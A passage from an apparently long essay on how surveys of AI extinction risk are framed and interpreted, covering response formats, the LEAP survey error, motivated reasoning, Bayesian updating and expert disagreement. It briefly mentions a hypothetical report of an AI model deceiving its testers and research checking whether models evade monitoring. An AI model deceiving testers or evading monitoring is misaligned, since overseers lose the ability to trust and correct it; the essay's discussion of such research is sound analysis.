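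Adding the deadline "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by an amount that chance could explain. Respondents may have overlooked the phrase, or they may believe that if AI causes extinction at all, it will do so within that time.

The same researchers also divided 100% among good and bad outcomes, assuming machines would surpass people at every task. That assumption should make extinction more likely, but the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, well below the means in the table, and the median was again 5%. Someone who wants to give extinction 60% has to take those points from the other outcomes, which may lead people with the highest estimates to lower them.

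So changes of wording moved the researchers' median by a factor of two at most. But all these questions asked for a percentage.

### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers tried two question formats with the public. They first asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the survey site Prolific, to give the chance of various catastrophes as percentages. Later they showed the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person ever dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each catastrophe.

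| Median chance by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for extinction by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In the first survey, the median participant thought extinction by AI was about as likely as drawing the ace of spades from a pack of cards. In the second, the median participant thought it was a third as likely as a given baby becoming president. No plausible news between the two surveys could justify a change that large.

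The organisers changed both the format and the examples at once, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed testing them separately by giving some people the lightning example as a percentage (0.0003%) and others odds with only familiar examples, such as the roll of a die.

Earlier research suggests that both the response scale and comparisons with other risks affect people's estimates. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their estimates, and seeing the probabilities of other risks didn't reduce this effect. The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they didn't make people's answers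 agree better with their ratings on other scales.

The low figures may be no closer to people's beliefs than the high ones. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team removed the rarest events from the examples, several participants chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction by AI was as unlikely as anything on the list. Similarly, a person who types 2% may mean "small, but not zero". Ruth, the pharmacist, puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a hundred thousand. As a percentage, that is 0.001%, and someone less used to dosage calculations might well round it up to 1%.

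Karger's example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, she told interviewers that she was an optimist about extinction from AI, and when they asked whether she meant zero, she said maybe 15%. An optimist could call almost any probability low, which is a reason not to read too much into a single percentage from someone who rarely uses percentages.

Examples of rare events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to one in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around one in 50,000, so the example had brought her closer to it. Lightning gave her a known risk to compare with stings, and such a comparison is harder to make for extinction.

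### Would experts and superforecasters shift as much?

Nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave that interview in 2024. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee speaking personally expected a smaller effect in those groups, because most of the experts already had considered views that the format was less likely to influence, and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than the public. A reader agreed but pointed out that an effect much smaller than the public's could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would become about 3.8 in a million and the experts' 3% would become 3 in a million, making the superforecasters slightly more worried than the experts.

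The tournament provides some evidence against so large an effect. The percentage format didn't stop either group from going far below 1% when they thought the evidence justified it, even without examples to prompt them. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and both groups gave 0.004% for extinction from natural events by 2100. But the format is most likely to matter for questions like those about AI, where forecasters have to turn a vague impression into a number. For natural disasters, they can calculate from a long record.

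Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their AI researchers. They think examples would be unlikely to lower the answers radically, because the researchers who had thought most about the risks gave higher figures. This is only modest reassurance, because people who have thought more about AI haven't necessarily had more practice with odds. They may have read about dangerous AI for years and seen only percentages.

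The institute has started studying the problem. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed testing whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. They also planned to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as lightning, since comparing may be easier than producing a number. One reader suggested asking first for a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it.

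Pavel Atanasov, a colleague of Karger's, led an experiment on questions with known answers, like the one about stings. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that with only a few hundred participants so far he didn't know whether the result would last. Even if it does, applying it to an event that has never happened would require assuming that the format that works best for questions about wasps and lightning also works best there.

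### The panel's question about other people's answers

Researchers can be misled by their own wording too. In 2025 the first report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days. But the experts had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Nobody had asked them for the chance of the rapid scenario.

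The error came to light through titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and through Yarrow Bouchard, who had noticed it first. The report had mixed up three questions:

1. How likely is rapid progress by 2030? (The main text described the results this way.)
2. How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"? (A footnote described them this way.)
3. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? (The experts answered this.)

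The probability of rapid progress can be very different from the probability that a panel will choose "rapid", or from the share of panellists expected to choose it. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and would wrongly see it 20% of the time if progress were slower, so she gives the panel a 36% chance of choosing "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). Suppose she also expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The institute scored these answers by squared error, under which the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the possible results. She should therefore answer 35% (0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20), although she gives rapid progress only a 23% chance.

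The calculation also works in reverse. If an expert with the same expectations about the panel answered 23% to the question as written, she must have thought rapid progress only about 5% likely (0.046 × 85 + 0.954 × 20 ≈ 23). So the published figure could reflect a belief of 23% if people answered the simple question, or of about 5% if they answered the question as written.

It is unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread the question. The institute had already dropped a question about students' use of AI from its analysis because so many people misunderstood it.

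The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Karger defended the design, arguing that a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if somebody decides in 2030 whether it happened, and that the panel as a whole is a better judge than any one member. He added that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the other findings were still valid, but would have asked people for their own probability as well as a prediction the institute could score.

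Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Panellists who expected less progress than that had no option that matched their view, and such an ambitious slow scenario may have made the faster ones seem more ordinary. AI's progress since then has made fast scenarios easier to believe, but a scale that leaves out some respondents' views still distorts their answers.

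### Which comparisons between groups survive

Framing effects probably explain little of the gap between experts and the public in Pew's 2024 surveys. Both groups answered the same questions by choosing among phrases such as "more concerned than excited", so nobody had to express a tiny probability. The two groups may still have pictured different things when they read "AI", but this would have to explain why 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited. The same holds for the two questions Pew broke down by education, where people with more schooling gave higher ratings of risk but were less concerned overall. People at every level of schooling answered both questions, so the wording determined which kind of worry Pew measured but didn't favour one level.

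Comparisons over time are sound as long as the question stays the same, as Grace and colleagues' question about AI advances did between 2022 and 2023. The much higher estimates from the audience at the Harvard event can't be compared directly with the researchers' 5%, because the organisers changed the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that they added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which invites people to imagine that nobody restrains AI, and asked the audience to choose from ranges, whereas the researchers had typed a number.

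The public ranked between superforecasters and experts only when it answered in percentages. Until the other two groups also answer in the alternative format, nobody can say whether the public is more or less worried about extinction than either of them.

The AI researchers' 5% can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.38% either, because only the researchers' question counted permanent disempowerment. That question also had no deadline, but this matters less because adding one left the researchers' median unchanged.

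The tournament's comparison of AI experts and superforecasters is better, because both groups answered the same questions in the same format. If asking for odds had lowered both medians by the same factor, the experts' median would still have been eight times the superforecasters', though the gap of 2.6 percentage points would have almost vanished. The order of the groups probably doesn't depend on the format, because they also disagreed on questions that don't call for tiny numbers, such as the chance of explosive economic growth and whether regulators would act in time.

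The finding that experts gave a higher estimate than superforecasters is more secure than the finding that it was eight times higher. If experts tended to express "unlikely but real" as 3% and superforecasters expressed the same impression as 0.4%, part of the ratio would come from how the two groups use numbers. That would fit the similar ratio for nuclear war and the lack of a gap for natural disasters, but so would a real disagreement about how fragile civilisation is. Asking a random half of each group for odds and the other half for percentages would show whether the format affects the two groups equally.

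## Motivated reasoning: interest, identity and belief

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one has a stake in. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, compare it to the work of a lawyer, who looks for arguments to support a side already chosen. The stake can be money, pride or a place among friends. An AI engineer whose savings are in her employer's shares has a reason to hope AI is safe, and a campaigner whose salary depends on public alarm has a reason to find it dangerous. People who understand a question perfectly and answer it sincerely can still lean towards the answer that suits them, and they may not notice that they are doing so.

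### Four explanations for a convenient belief

Suppose the engineer reads a report that a new AI model deceived its testers, and concludes that the danger is small. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could three other things.

| Explanation | What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | She searched harder for faults in the report because she wanted it to be wrong | Changing her stake, but not the evidence, changes her verdict |
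| Different starting assumptions | She already thought the danger very small, and the report raised her credence by a reasonable amount | People with the same starting credence and no stake react to the report as she does |
| Lying | The report alarmed her, but she says otherwise | Her private answers or her bets differ from what she says in public |
| Selection | She thought AI was safe before she applied for the job | Her views on the day she was hired match her views years later |

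Researchers can't easily give people shares at random to see whose opinions change, so they use substitutes, such as paying people for accurate answers. If payment changes the answers, something other than the evidence, such as a stake in the outcome or carelessness, was affecting people's original answers. This method works only for questions whose answers will be known soon.

Different starting assumptions are easy to mistake for bias, because both leave people disagreeing after seeing the same evidence. For example, the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could have assessed a finding without bias, agreed on how strong it was, and still disagreed about AI.

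### What each group stands to gain

Researchers at AI companies have reasons not to worry about AI. Their pay and shares may lose value if governments restrict their companies' products, and it is painful to think that one's own work could end in disaster. University researchers also take pride in their work, and some depend on company money to pay for computers and students.

Safety researchers have personal motives for believing that AI is dangerous. Their grants, jobs and standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and many of their friends work on the same problem. A researcher who came to think the danger was overblown could lose their career and their social circle.

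Leaders of AI companies have mixed incentives. A frightening product attracts regulators, but it also sounds powerful, which may impress investors and recruits. They may also welcome strict rules if only the richest companies can afford to follow them.

Superforecasters have a reputation for not getting carried away, and a forecast of human extinction can embarrass them only if it seems too high. If extinction happens, no one will be left to criticize a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance, but if everyone is alive in 2051, one who gave it a 30% chance by 2050 will look foolish to many people.

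The public has stakes too. Ruth, the hospital pharmacist, fears that young pharmacists will lose skills she spent years acquiring. She may be right, but the belief is also flattering to her.

Every group has a motive, so a list of motives can't show which group is biased. Identifying bias requires evidence that having a stake changes people's judgement, and by how much. Researchers have looked for such evidence among experts on chemicals and nuclear waste for more than thirty years.

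### Toxicologists and nuclear waste

Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, summarise a 1992 study that compared 170 American toxicologists with 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. Industry toxicologists considered chemicals less harmful than university and government toxicologists did. The researchers called this "affiliation bias".

Two later surveys repeated some of the questions. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports replies from 150 Canadian toxicologists, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports replies from 312 British ones. In the table, the general statement is that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's reaction. The cancer statement is that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans.

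| Percentage who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cancer statement | 22 | 49 | 53 |
| Canada, general statement | 68 | 72 | 68 |
| Canada, cancer statement | 42 | 58 | 56 |
| Britain, general statement | 52 | 37 | 50 |
| Britain, cancer statement | 30 | 39 | 35 |

In Canada, industry toxicologists had about as much general faith in animal tests as toxicologists in universities and government. When the question described a test that had found cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry, compared with 13 in universities and 12 in government. In Britain it fell by 22 points in industry and 15 in government, and rose by 2 in universities. We would expect this pattern if people trusted a method until it produced a result that was bad for their employer.

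Toxicologists also have a scientific reason to doubt such tests. Of the British toxicologists, 86% thought that animal studies exaggerate the danger to humans because some chemicals cause cancer only at high doses. People in industry, who do more product testing than academics, may have seen this more often. Employment could then affect opinion through experience rather than interest.

The employer gap also shrank from one survey to the next. Industry and university toxicologists were 27 points apart on the cancer statement in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had 37 to 60 people each, so chance alone could produce a gap that size, and it could also produce the British gap. The three surveys are more convincing together because industry came lowest in each.

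Gender accounts for part of the difference. Women made up 38% of the British respondents in universities but 23% of those in industry, and women were more likely than men to accept the cancer statement. If they were 20 points more likely to accept it, gender would explain 3 points of the 10-point difference.

British academics were also over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to call alcoholic drinks a moderate or high risk, and the same was true of suntanning. Neither has much to do with the chemical industry, and a chemical company has little reason to want its staff relaxed about them. The difference may instead arise because cautious people are more likely to choose university jobs, which would be selection rather than motivated reasoning. Slovic and colleagues did not try to decide among these explanations and called for research to separate them.

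The gap between toxicologists and the public was larger than the gap between toxicologists with different employers. Of the Canadian public, 82% accepted the cancer statement, compared with 51% of all the toxicologists. Part of this gap comes from knowledge, because toxicologists learn that the dose determines the harm, while many other people treat any exposure to a dangerous chemical as harmful. Members of a profession can therefore have different stakes and still share knowledge that sets them apart from everyone else.

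*Politics and scientific expertise* reports the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and its waste. Across research fields, those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations, private research laboratories or as business consultants. Federal facilities produced some of the waste that states were being asked to accept, so both the federal government and the states had a stake in the issue.

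Life scientists saw more nuclear risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. A biologist may know more about what radiation does to living tissue, and a physicist more about how to contain it. But life scientists were also more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented, a moral view that measuring radiation can't prove or disprove. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* reports that women scientists saw more nuclear risk than men, and that differences in scientific training did not explain this.

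*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, appears to describe the same scientists, members of a national scientific association living in Colorado and New Mexico. Two-thirds of those invited in Colorado and three-quarters in New Mexico replied, so non-response is less of a worry than in surveys of AI researchers. Asked the same questions, 25% of the scientists saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in storing nuclear waste permanently, compared with 35% of members of business associations, 56% of the public and 69% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The scientists saw less risk than the business people, which is the opposite of what we would expect if commercial interest were the main influence.

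Political ideology was an important predictor of how much risk state legislators saw, but not of how much scientists saw. This is some reassurance about experts working within their own subject. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values and ideologies influence scientists' views of risk, particularly at the limits of their expertise. AI researchers who estimate the chance of extinction are well past those limits, because the answer depends on much besides AI.

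### Employers and opinions about AI

In the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey of AI experts, McClain and colleagues report that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. With about 670 university experts and 210 company experts, the margin of error on this 21-point gap is about 8 points.

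The two groups were closer in their views of the government. Of the university experts, 56% had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively, compared with 48% of the company experts. The gap was 13 points wider when the question was about companies. If academics were simply more distrustful, the two gaps should be about the same size, so something connected with working for a company probably matters.

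If employees of AI companies trust those companies more than outsiders do, motivated reasoning could be the cause, since people don't like to think that their employer is irresponsible. But selection could also explain the difference, because people who distrust AI companies are less likely to join them. Employees may also know about safety work that outsiders can't see. To separate these explanations, researchers could question the same people before and after they move from a university to a company. If their views changed only after the move, that would count against selection, though new information could still explain the change.

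Distrust of companies is also different from fear of catastrophe. Researchers in industry and in universities gave Grace and colleagues the same median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. If shares and salaries made people much calmer about catastrophe, the industry estimate should have been lower. Another influence may have offset the effect of money, because people in industry see the most capable systems first and may find them more alarming. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the point, and it doesn't support the idea that company money keeps researchers' estimates from being higher.

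### Identity and scientific knowledge

Most people have no financial stake in a debate about risk, but they may have a social one. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their numeracy. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy. They should have been more worried if ignorance explained why many Americans weren't.

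Values mattered much more. People who favoured equality and collective action gave climate change an average rating of 7.4, while those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom gave it 3.15. Higher test scores went with slightly more worry in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the hierarchical one (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the people who knew most. The same thing happened with nuclear power. Going from well below average to well above it on the tests would widen the climate gap by only about one point, while the average gap was already more than four.

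Kahan and colleagues think people form beliefs that protect their place in a group. One person's opinion of climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can damage that person's friendships. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change may lose the goodwill of colleagues, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Knowledge helps people find evidence for what their group believes and explain away evidence against it. The researchers called this their best provisional explanation and said it needed to be tested in experiments.

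The same pressures could affect beliefs about AI. A member of a company's safety team who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million might regularly have to defend that figure to colleagues, as might an economist who put it at 30%.

### Two objections to Kahan's explanation

Kahan's team later ran an experiment on what they called motivated numeracy. They showed participants a table of results from an invented study, designed so that a quick glance would suggest the wrong answer, and asked what the results showed. For example, a table might show that crime fell in 150 cities with a gun ban and rose in 50, while it fell in 90 cities without a ban and rose in 10. More cities improved with the ban, but the proportion that improved was lower (75% against 90%). People who were good with numbers did better than others when the table was about skin cream or when the right answer suited their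 politics, but this advantage disappeared when the right answer went against their politics.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that experiments reversing a study's result often can't identify a motive behind readers' reasoning. Reversing the result changes whether readers will like it, but also other things that affect reasoning, such as whether it fits what they already believe.

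Even a reader with no stake in the answer should be more suspicious of a surprising result. Suppose she is 90% sure that a safety method works. She assumes that four studies in five are sound and report the truth, and that the fifth is flawed and equally likely to report either answer. If a study finds that the method works, she should think it 88% likely to be sound (0.72 ÷ 0.82). If an otherwise identical study finds that it doesn't, she should think it only 44% likely to be sound (0.08 ÷ 0.18). She would look biased to anyone who didn't know what she believed beforehand. The industry toxicologists' apparent bias could have the same explanation, since they may have had other reasons to think that few chemicals cause cancer in people.

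Other researchers have also had trouble repeating the result on numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan's research group questioned on its website whether one of the failures was a convincing replication (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017). Kahan's team had also argued that small convenience samples might not include enough typical Americans.

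Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People with higher numeracy scores were more often right, and their advantage was just as large when the right answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the topic of the original study, accuracy depended on politics among the less numerate half of participants rather than the more numerate half.

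However, participants in the study were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political side, and the gap was still 8.1 points after the researchers accounted for their prior beliefs. The experiment therefore supports the existence of motivated reasoning, but not the claim that clever people are more prone to it.

European results are similar. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. They reported reproducing the effect but found no greater polarisation among the most numerate, although Stagnaro and colleagues count the study as a failed replication. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that people judged evidence in line with their attitudes, but its results on whether numeracy changes this were inconclusive.

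None of these experiments overturns the 2012 survey, which measured opinions about climate change rather than the reading of a table and found that better-informed people were more divided. They may have used their knowledge to defend their group, or they may have heard more of its arguments.

### Party, schooling and AI

If opinion on AI followed the climate pattern, schooling would increase worry in one party and reduce it in the other. A poll that reported worry only by education could miss this. Suppose that 45% of Democrats without degrees are worried, compared with 60% of those with degrees, and that the figures for Republicans are 35% and 25%. If the parties are the same size at each level of schooling, overall worry is 40% among people without degrees and 42.5% among people with them, and a pollster would conclude that education hardly matters.

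The polls described so far can't show whether this is happening, because they sort people by party or by education but not by both. In 2024, McClain and colleagues found a modest party gap on regulation, with 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans more concerned that the government would do too little than too much. A year later, almost equal shares of the two parties told Pew they were more concerned than excited. If graduates were divided by party at that time, people without degrees must have been divided in the opposite direction, which seems unlikely.

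By March 2026, Democrats were 21 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. If AI is becoming a party issue, as climate change did, the gap may now be wider among graduates than among non-graduates. Pollsters could check this by reporting the party gap separately for people with and without degrees.

### Warnings from people with something to lose

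Some people who work for AI companies say the danger is high, which financial self-interest alone wouldn't predict. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had a financial interest in public confidence, and Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic. Courts often give extra weight to a statement that harms the speaker, because people seldom invent such statements.

Sceptics reply that people can also benefit from giving warnings. A researcher who says her company's next model could be catastrophic also implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, which may raise the value of her shares. High estimates of the risk may be the norm in a safety team, so members may have to justify low ones. Someone who resigns over the risk can gain a large audience and a job offer from a non-profit.

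How strong this reply is depends on what the speaker gains or loses by giving the warning. It is fairly strong against a chief executive who talks about danger in general terms while raising money. It is weaker against an employee who supports a rule that would delay her own company's products, or who leaves before her shares vest. It hardly applies to the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, because one answer combined into a median brings nobody fame or investment.

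Giving up money to warn about AI is good evidence that a person believes the warning and isn't lying. It is much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because the approval of close colleagues can matter more to someone than shares.

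## Should the pattern change anyone's credence?

A belief that suits the person who holds it can still be true, so knowing why experts and superforecasters hold their views isn't enough to determine how much weight others should give those views. The right weight depends on how likely these groups would be to hold the same views if the danger were small.

### How much a pattern is worth

Suppose Daniel thinks the risk from AI is either high (a 10% chance of catastrophe this century) or low (a 0.1% chance), and his credence that it is high is 5%. He then learns that people who have studied the dangers of AI worry more than people who haven't. He thinks the probability of this pattern is 0.8 if the risk is high, because study would reveal the danger, and 0.2 if the risk is low.

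Daniel's credence of 5% corresponds to 50 high-risk worlds out of 1,000. The pattern would appear in 40 of those 50 (0.8 × 50) and in 190 of the other 950 (0.2 × 950). Of the 230 worlds with the pattern, 40 have a high risk, so his credence should rise to about 17%. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2) turns odds of 1 to 19 into 4 to 19.

A friend points out that worried people are more likely to take up the subject. Daniel decides that this selection effect would produce the pattern with probability 0.6 even if the risk were low. The pattern would now appear in 570 of the 950 low-risk worlds, so his credence should rise only to about 6.6% (40 ÷ 610). The likelihood ratio has fallen from 4 to 1.33, although the pattern itself has not changed.

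Daniel's credence in catastrophe itself changes less than these figures suggest. It starts at about 0.6% (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1%). After he learns of the pattern, it rises to 1.8% if he ignores selection and 0.75% if he allows for it.

He also has to accept that if people who had studied the dangers had turned out to be no more worried than others, his credence that the risk is high should have fallen to 1.3% without selection (10 ÷ 770), or 2.6% with it (10 ÷ 390). Someone who would have explained away calm among well-informed people, perhaps as loyalty to their employers, can't treat their worry as strong evidence.

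The superforecasters' low estimates are evidence too. Suppose Daniel thinks superforecasters would give low figures with probability 0.9 if the risk were low and 0.6 if it were high, because the contests that selected them favoured people who expect little change. The likelihood ratio is two-thirds (0.6 ÷ 0.9), which lowers his 17% to 12% and his 6.6% to 4.5%. Allowing for selection in both groups leaves him close to where he started.

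Daniel made up these probabilities, and no survey measures them. But the calculation shows how two people can accept every finding about who worries and still draw different conclusions, because one thinks selection would have produced the pattern anyway.

### Five ways to judge an expert

Daniel can't assess the technical arguments himself, so he needs some other basis for his probabilities. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The table applies them to the dispute over AI catastrophe.

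| Evidence | What a novice can look for | What the AI dispute offers |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One side answers every objection and the other can't | Both sides have answers, and long debate changed few minds |
| Agreement | Most other experts, thinking independently, take one side | Estimates run from near zero to near certainty, and many experts rely on the same arguments |
| Credentials | Degrees, prizes and ratings from other experts | Plenty for building AI, none for judging catastrophe |
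| Interests | Only one side has a reason to lean | Every side has one |
| Track record | Past answers that anyone can now check | Good records on AI progress, none on extinction |

Experts' interests help a novice decide whom to trust only when one side has more at stake than the other. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profits. A patient who knew this could sensibly put more trust in the non-profits. In the AI dispute, the non-profits have a stake as well. Goldman adds that a bias running through a whole field is harder for an outsider to notice than one person's.

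Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five kinds of evidence, but a novice who can't judge an expert's answers today seems no better able to judge the old ones. His solution is that time makes some answers easy to check. In 2000, few people could work out whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Forecasts of what AI can do become checkable in the same way, often within a year or two. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked in time to help anyone choose whom to trust.

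Goldman also distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. Many AI safety researchers are experts on catastrophe in the weak sense, but nobody can yet show that anyone is an expert on it in the strong sense.

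Some philosophers expect less from experts than Goldman does. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are prone to nearly all the same biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than those of novices. The 2022 tournament is evidence against the second claim, at least for short-range questions, because experts and superforecasters both did far better than the educated public. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by judging the issue for themselves, but argues for giving up on Goldman's problem instead of solving it.

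### Fields that outsiders can't check

Track records are easier to find in some fields than in others. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed and "subtle" if they can't. A mechanic's customer knows whether the car starts, but most people can't tell a good proof in number theory from nonsense.

Outsiders can sometimes check a subtle field through a linked one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise other experts. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

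AI researchers have earned trust in building AI, because anyone can see whether a program runs. But their working products are almost no evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are right. Working reactors are evidence for the physics behind them because they would fail if that physics were badly wrong, whereas no AI product would fail if the extinction estimates were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

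Parts of the problem of forecasting AI catastrophe can be tested, so the field is not a complete island. For example, researchers can check whether a model tries to evade monitoring and whether the monitoring catches it. Nguyen suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for a field whose tests exist but are obscure, such as high finance around the time of the mortgage crash. The term seems to fit forecasting AI catastrophe.

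People on a cognitive island have to choose their experts using their own judgement of the subject. If that judgement is faulty, they will tend to pick advisers who share the fault and reinforce it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he thinks it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. A reader who already fears AI will probably find alarmed researchers the most sensible, while a doubtful reader will prefer the sceptics, and both will become more confident in their views.

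### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument from knowledge assumes that people who know more about AI worry more about it, which is false for most kinds of knowledge. People who scored higher on tests of AI knowledge were slightly less afraid, self-rated knowledge had almost no link with concern, and people who work in AI are much more hopeful than the public. The assumption does hold for people who know the case for danger well, but they are also the most likely to have been worried before they learned it, so the pattern is weak evidence, as in Daniel's second calculation.

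The second premise is that people who know more about a subject are more likely to be right about it. This is reasonable for predictions of what AI will be able to do, since AI's recent results surprised the experts less than the superforecasters. Nobody has shown that it holds for predictions of catastrophe, which depends on many things besides AI. The conclusion that worry is "warranted" is also vague, because people can accept the AI researchers' 5% estimate and still disagree about how worried to be.

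The first premise of the argument from forecasting is closer to the truth. Superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than AI experts did, though individual superforecasters varied greatly. But the premise fails if "the best forecasters" means those who have since proved most accurate, because the most accurate participants in the tournament were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

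Its second premise, that the best forecasters are more likely to be right about the future, has less support. Superforecasters only tied with experts on the questions that have resolved, and they did worse on AI. No one yet knows whether they are better at judging events decades away. The argument also lacks a standard for how much worry a 0.38% chance deserves.

Both groups' estimates are still evidence, so there is reason to hold a credence between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Where in that range it should fall depends on how people should respond to disagreement, which philosophers dispute.

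### When informed people disagree

Suppose Ruth, the hospital pharmacist, and an equally careful colleague work out the same dose, and she gets 40 mg while he gets 45 mg. The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen hold that each should give the two answers equal weight until they can check. If Ruth reasoned that her colleague must have made a mistake because he didn't get 40, she would be using the disputed answer to settle the dispute. By the same rule, someone who thinks AI experts and superforecasters are equally likely to be right should give their estimates equal weight, even if she finds one side's arguments more convincing.

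The main objection is that this rule ignores how good anyone's reasons are. If Ruth did the sum correctly, the evidence supports 40 mg, and taking 45 mg just as seriously would move her away from that answer. Defenders of equal weight reply that her colleague feels just as sure as she does, so a rule that lets whoever is right keep their answer will in practice lead both to keep theirs.

The rule applies only between equals, and in deep disputes it can be hard to tell who is an equal. Elga argued that people who disagree about a contested moral question usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side has to accept the other as equally reliable. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project were in a similar position, because they disagreed about how the world works well beyond AI.

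Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, argued that people should weigh the reasons themselves. In his early work he held that someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not change her mind much because an equal disagrees. But people can have good reason to doubt their own reasoning. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) gives the example of someone who learns that hypnosis made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine. She should doubt the belief, although hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. Kelly later moved to a view on which other people's opinions count as evidence alongside the original reasons. This answers the objection but doesn't specify how much each should count, and a person who can't assess the reasons has little to go on except the opinions.

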